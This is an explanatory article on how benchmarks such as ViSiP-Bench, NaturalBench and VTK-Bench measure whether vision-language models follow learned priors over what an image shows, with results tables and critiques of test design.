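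Their own benchmark, ViSiP-Bench, finds each model's prior separately. It has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about scenes that are rare but possible, such as a square watermelon. A typical item might show a black swan and ask for its color, with the options white, black, gray and brown. The procedure is:

1. Ask the question without the image. The prompt tells the model to guess if it can't see one. Suppose it answers "white".
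2. Drop the question for this model if the no-image answer is already correct.
3. Ask again with the image, using exactly the same prompt.
4. Record whether the model is now correct, repeats its earlier answer, or gives a different wrong answer.

The prior adherence rate is the share of remaining questions on which the model repeats its no-image answer. The last column of the table shows what remains after the two columns before it.

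| Model | Correct without image (of 4,500) | Repeats no-image answer | Correct with image | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 26.0% | 69.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 28.6% | 68.0% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 | 30.4% | 65.9% | 3.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 102 | 30.0% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 147 | 42.7% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 381 | 72.1% | 21.5% | 6.4% |

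Without the images, GPT-5.5 got 39 questions right, while random guessing would get about 1,125, so the questions set up a conflict between what the model expects and what the image shows. When the top three models were wrong with the image, they repeated their no-image answer almost nine times out of ten. If their errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, they would have repeated it one time in three. This is strong evidence that the models' expectations influence their errors, though the expected answer may also be the easiest wrong option to mistake for the correct one.

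In all six open-source model families that Ma and colleagues tested, the largest model had a lower rate of prior adherence than the smallest. In the InternVL3.5 family, for instance, the rate fell from 51.5% with 2 billion parameters to 30.0% with 38 billion. Ma and colleagues conclude that prior adherence doesn't improve with model size, but these results suggest that larger size reduces it without eliminating it.

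For models that reveal their probabilities, Ma and colleagues also measure how far the image moves the correct answer, even if the final choice stays the same:

gain = ln [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of the correct answer without and with the image. If "black" rises from 1% to 40% while "white" stays ahead at 55%, the gain is about 4.2. The model has used the image, but the prior still determines the answer. If the gain were near zero, the model would probably have failed to detect the color.

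Removing the image reveals only priors that the question's wording triggers. "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't name the animal, so a model may have to recognize a bird in the image before its prior favors the answer "two." Finding that kind of prior requires altering the image instead of removing it.

### Two images with opposite answers

VQA v2 already pairs similar images that have different answers, but the usual score still gives credit for each question separately. *NaturalBench* (2024) gives credit for whole pairs. Each of its items combines two photographs and two questions so that the answers alternate. Suppose a cat is on a chair and a dog is on the floor in photograph 1, and they have swapped places in photograph 2:

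| Question | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cat on the chair? | yes | no |
| Is the dog on the chair? | no | yes |

*NaturalBench* reports question accuracy, which requires the right answer to one question for both images, and image accuracy, which requires the right answers to both questions for one image. Group accuracy requires all four answers to be right, as *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features* (2024) explains. These are the scores that some simple strategies would get on the example:

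| Strategy | Ordinary accuracy | Question accuracy | Image accuracy | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Yes" about the cat, "no" about the dog | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| "Yes" for photograph 1, "no" for photograph 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |

A model that always answers "yes" falls from 50% to zero on all three paired scores. Question accuracy is the most useful for detecting priors, because any model that ignores the image and gives the same answer to a question every time scores zero. Group accuracy also detects models that ignore the question.

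*NaturalBench* has 10,000 items checked by people. It uses pairs of photographs that models such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, had confused. ChatGPT then wrote questions with different answers for the two images. People scored above 90%, while GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024 struggled. Choosing pairs that confused CLIP may make the test especially hard for models with similar image encoders, so a low score can reflect poor recognition as well as reliance on a prior.

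### Images that contradict a familiar fact

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, changed familiar things slightly and asked models to count. They added a leg to an animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo, or a row to a chessboard. For the animals, they proceeded as follows:

1. A language model listed 100 well-known animals.
2. An image generator drew each one from the side and then added a leg.
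3. People kept only pictures that clearly showed the extra leg, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five.
4. The models answered "How many legs does this animal have?" and a reworded version, at three image sizes.

For an image of a puma with five legs, the correct answer is "5", and "4" counts as biased. Step 3 matters because image generators also have priors. When Vo and colleagues requested an Audi logo with five rings, the generator often drew the usual four.

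Five leading models of early 2025 correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images. On altered versions, their average accuracy was 2.12% for animal legs and 17.05% across all seven kinds of image. About three quarters of their answers were wrong but would be expected for the unaltered images. On yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", accuracy was 100% on the original images and 25.11% on the altered ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, ordinary accuracy would be 63%, but the score would be about 25% if both answers in a pair had to be right.

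Newer models score higher on the same benchmark. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) reports 50.8% for GPT-6 Luna, 62.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 74.7% for Qwen3.8-27B on a sample of 128 questions. The mix of questions in the sample may differ from that in the full set, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The original images have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. Testers can avoid this problem by making new images and keeping them private.

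A test should always include the original images as well as the altered ones. A model that always added one to the expected number would get every question about an extra leg right, but it would get every ordinary animal wrong. A test with only altered images would have the same weakness that let the inverted random guesser do well on VQA-CP.

PriVE-Bench, from *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026), tests models on both original and altered images. It sorts answers into correct, prior-following and other, so that a vague answer doesn't count as evidence of a prior. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the original images and 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Since both models missed over a fifth of the questions about the original images, a tester should also report accuracy on only the altered images whose originals the model got right.

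### Bad eyesight or a strong prior?

Vo and colleagues have some evidence that when a model says a five-legged puma has four legs, the cause is not simply a failure to detect the fifth. A simple classifier reached 95.26% on leg counting using only the output of vision encoders, so the information seems to have been available to the rest of the model. Removing or changing the background raised average accuracy over all tasks from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of biased answers by more than half. Familiar backgrounds therefore seem to trigger the expected answer, although removing them may also make counting easier.

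Models sometimes score higher when they can see the image in more detail. Zhang and colleagues raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 74.7% to 78.4% by making it process images in finer detail, and to 91.1% by also building a counting procedure into its weights. They had developed both changes partly on other questions from this benchmark, so the gain might be smaller on a new benchmark. When Sun and colleagues gave models cropped and enlarged views of the relevant part of the image, the closed models improved, but several open ones did not.

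Longer reasoning has had mixed effects. For the reasoning models that Vo and colleagues studied, accuracy rose to about 40% as the models reasoned more, then fell as they reasoned further. In Ma and colleagues' test, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step raised the share of questions on which it repeated the answer it gave without the image from 42.7% to 47.7%. A tester should therefore report the reasoning setting and, if possible, try more than one.

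### Separating prior knowledge from misleading text

A question's wording can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Sun and colleagues' main prompts state the usual fact before asking about the image, so a wrong answer might come from that statement or from what the model learned in training. Vo and colleagues criticize several earlier tests for including misleading statements in the prompt. These include ViLP, which has 600 altered images and sometimes puts a distracting fact in the question, and VLind-Bench, which has 2,576 altered images. Vo and colleagues report that the best scores in early 2025 were 70.0% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on ViLP and 89.4% for GPT-4o on VLind-Bench.

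Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VTK-Bench*, designed a test in which the image, the prompt and prior knowledge each point to a different answer. It has 300 items based on ViLP. One is about the number of propellers on a drone, with the options A (4), B (6) and C (8):

| Stage | Prompt suggests | Image shows | Answer from the image | Answer from the prompt | Answer from prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
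| Basic check | 4 | 4 | A | A | A |
| Prior check | nothing | no image | – | – | A |
| Conflict 1 | 6 | 8 | C | B | A |
| Conflict 2 | 8 | 6 | B | C | A |

Only items on which a model passes both checks count in the conflict stages. Without the prior check, a model that answered "4" by chance would seem to be following a prior it doesn't have. Lu and colleagues tested 11 open models, including these:

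| Model | Follows the image | Follows the prompt | Follows prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9% | 1.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

All 11 models followed prior knowledge more often than the misleading prompt. In the Qwen3-VL family, larger models were much less likely to follow the prompt, but the influence of prior knowledge fell by a smaller amount and less steadily. A developer who measured only overall accuracy would see the larger models improve without noticing that most of their remaining errors come from prior knowledge.

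The design may exaggerate the role of prior knowledge because the answer from prior knowledge is always option A, which is also the correct option in both checks. A model that always chose A would pass the checks and then appear to follow prior knowledge every time. Lu and colleagues swap the other two options between the conflict stages, but a tester should rotate all three and count only choices that don't depend on the order.

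The checks also don't show whether the model can count eight propellers. It can pass the basic check by knowing that drones usually have four, and it may answer four again if it can't count the eight. VLind-Bench handles this better because it tests knowledge and visual perception separately before it tests for bias. Another option is to hide everything but the propellers and ask the model to count them.

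### When following the prior is right

In a real photograph, a dog that seems to have five legs may well be standing in front of another dog. How much the prior should count depends on how clear the image is:

odds of five legs = odds before seeing the image × strength of the visual evidence

Suppose that one photographed dog in 10,000 has five legs, and that a blurred photograph is 1,000 times more likely to look the way it does if the dog has five legs than if it has four. The odds that the dog has five legs are then about 1 to 10, so "four" is the better answer. If a clear photograph raises the ratio to a million, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favor of five. A model that answers "four" for the blurred photograph and "five" for the clear one is using its prior correctly.

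To allow for this, the tester can have people answer the same questions under similar conditions and drop images on which they disagree, because people with limited time scored from about 45% to 96% on Vo and colleagues' benchmark. The tester can also show each image at several levels of blur. As the image gets clearer, the model should switch from the expected answer, or from saying that it can't tell, to what the image shows. If it gives the expected answer even for the sharpest version, uncertainty about the image is unlikely to explain the error.

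Altered images are also far more common in a test than in ordinary use, and the model isn't told this, so there is some reason for it to discount a strange image. Telling it to rely only on the image removes much of that reason. Vo and colleagues tried such instructions, and accuracy improved only marginally, so reasonable caution about strange images probably explains little of the failure they found.

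Weakening a model's priors can also make it less accurate on ordinary photographs, so tests should measure both effects. Ma and colleagues tested a method that penalizes the answers Qwen3-VL-8B gives without an image. The share of their questions on which the model repeated its no-image answer fell from 42.7% to 32.1%, but its accuracy on RealWorldQA, a test with ordinary photographs, fell from 71.5% to 53.1%. Their own method, which trains the model on sentences describing rare but real exceptions to its priors, lowered the share of repeated answers to 35.1%, with 71.7% accuracy on RealWorldQA.
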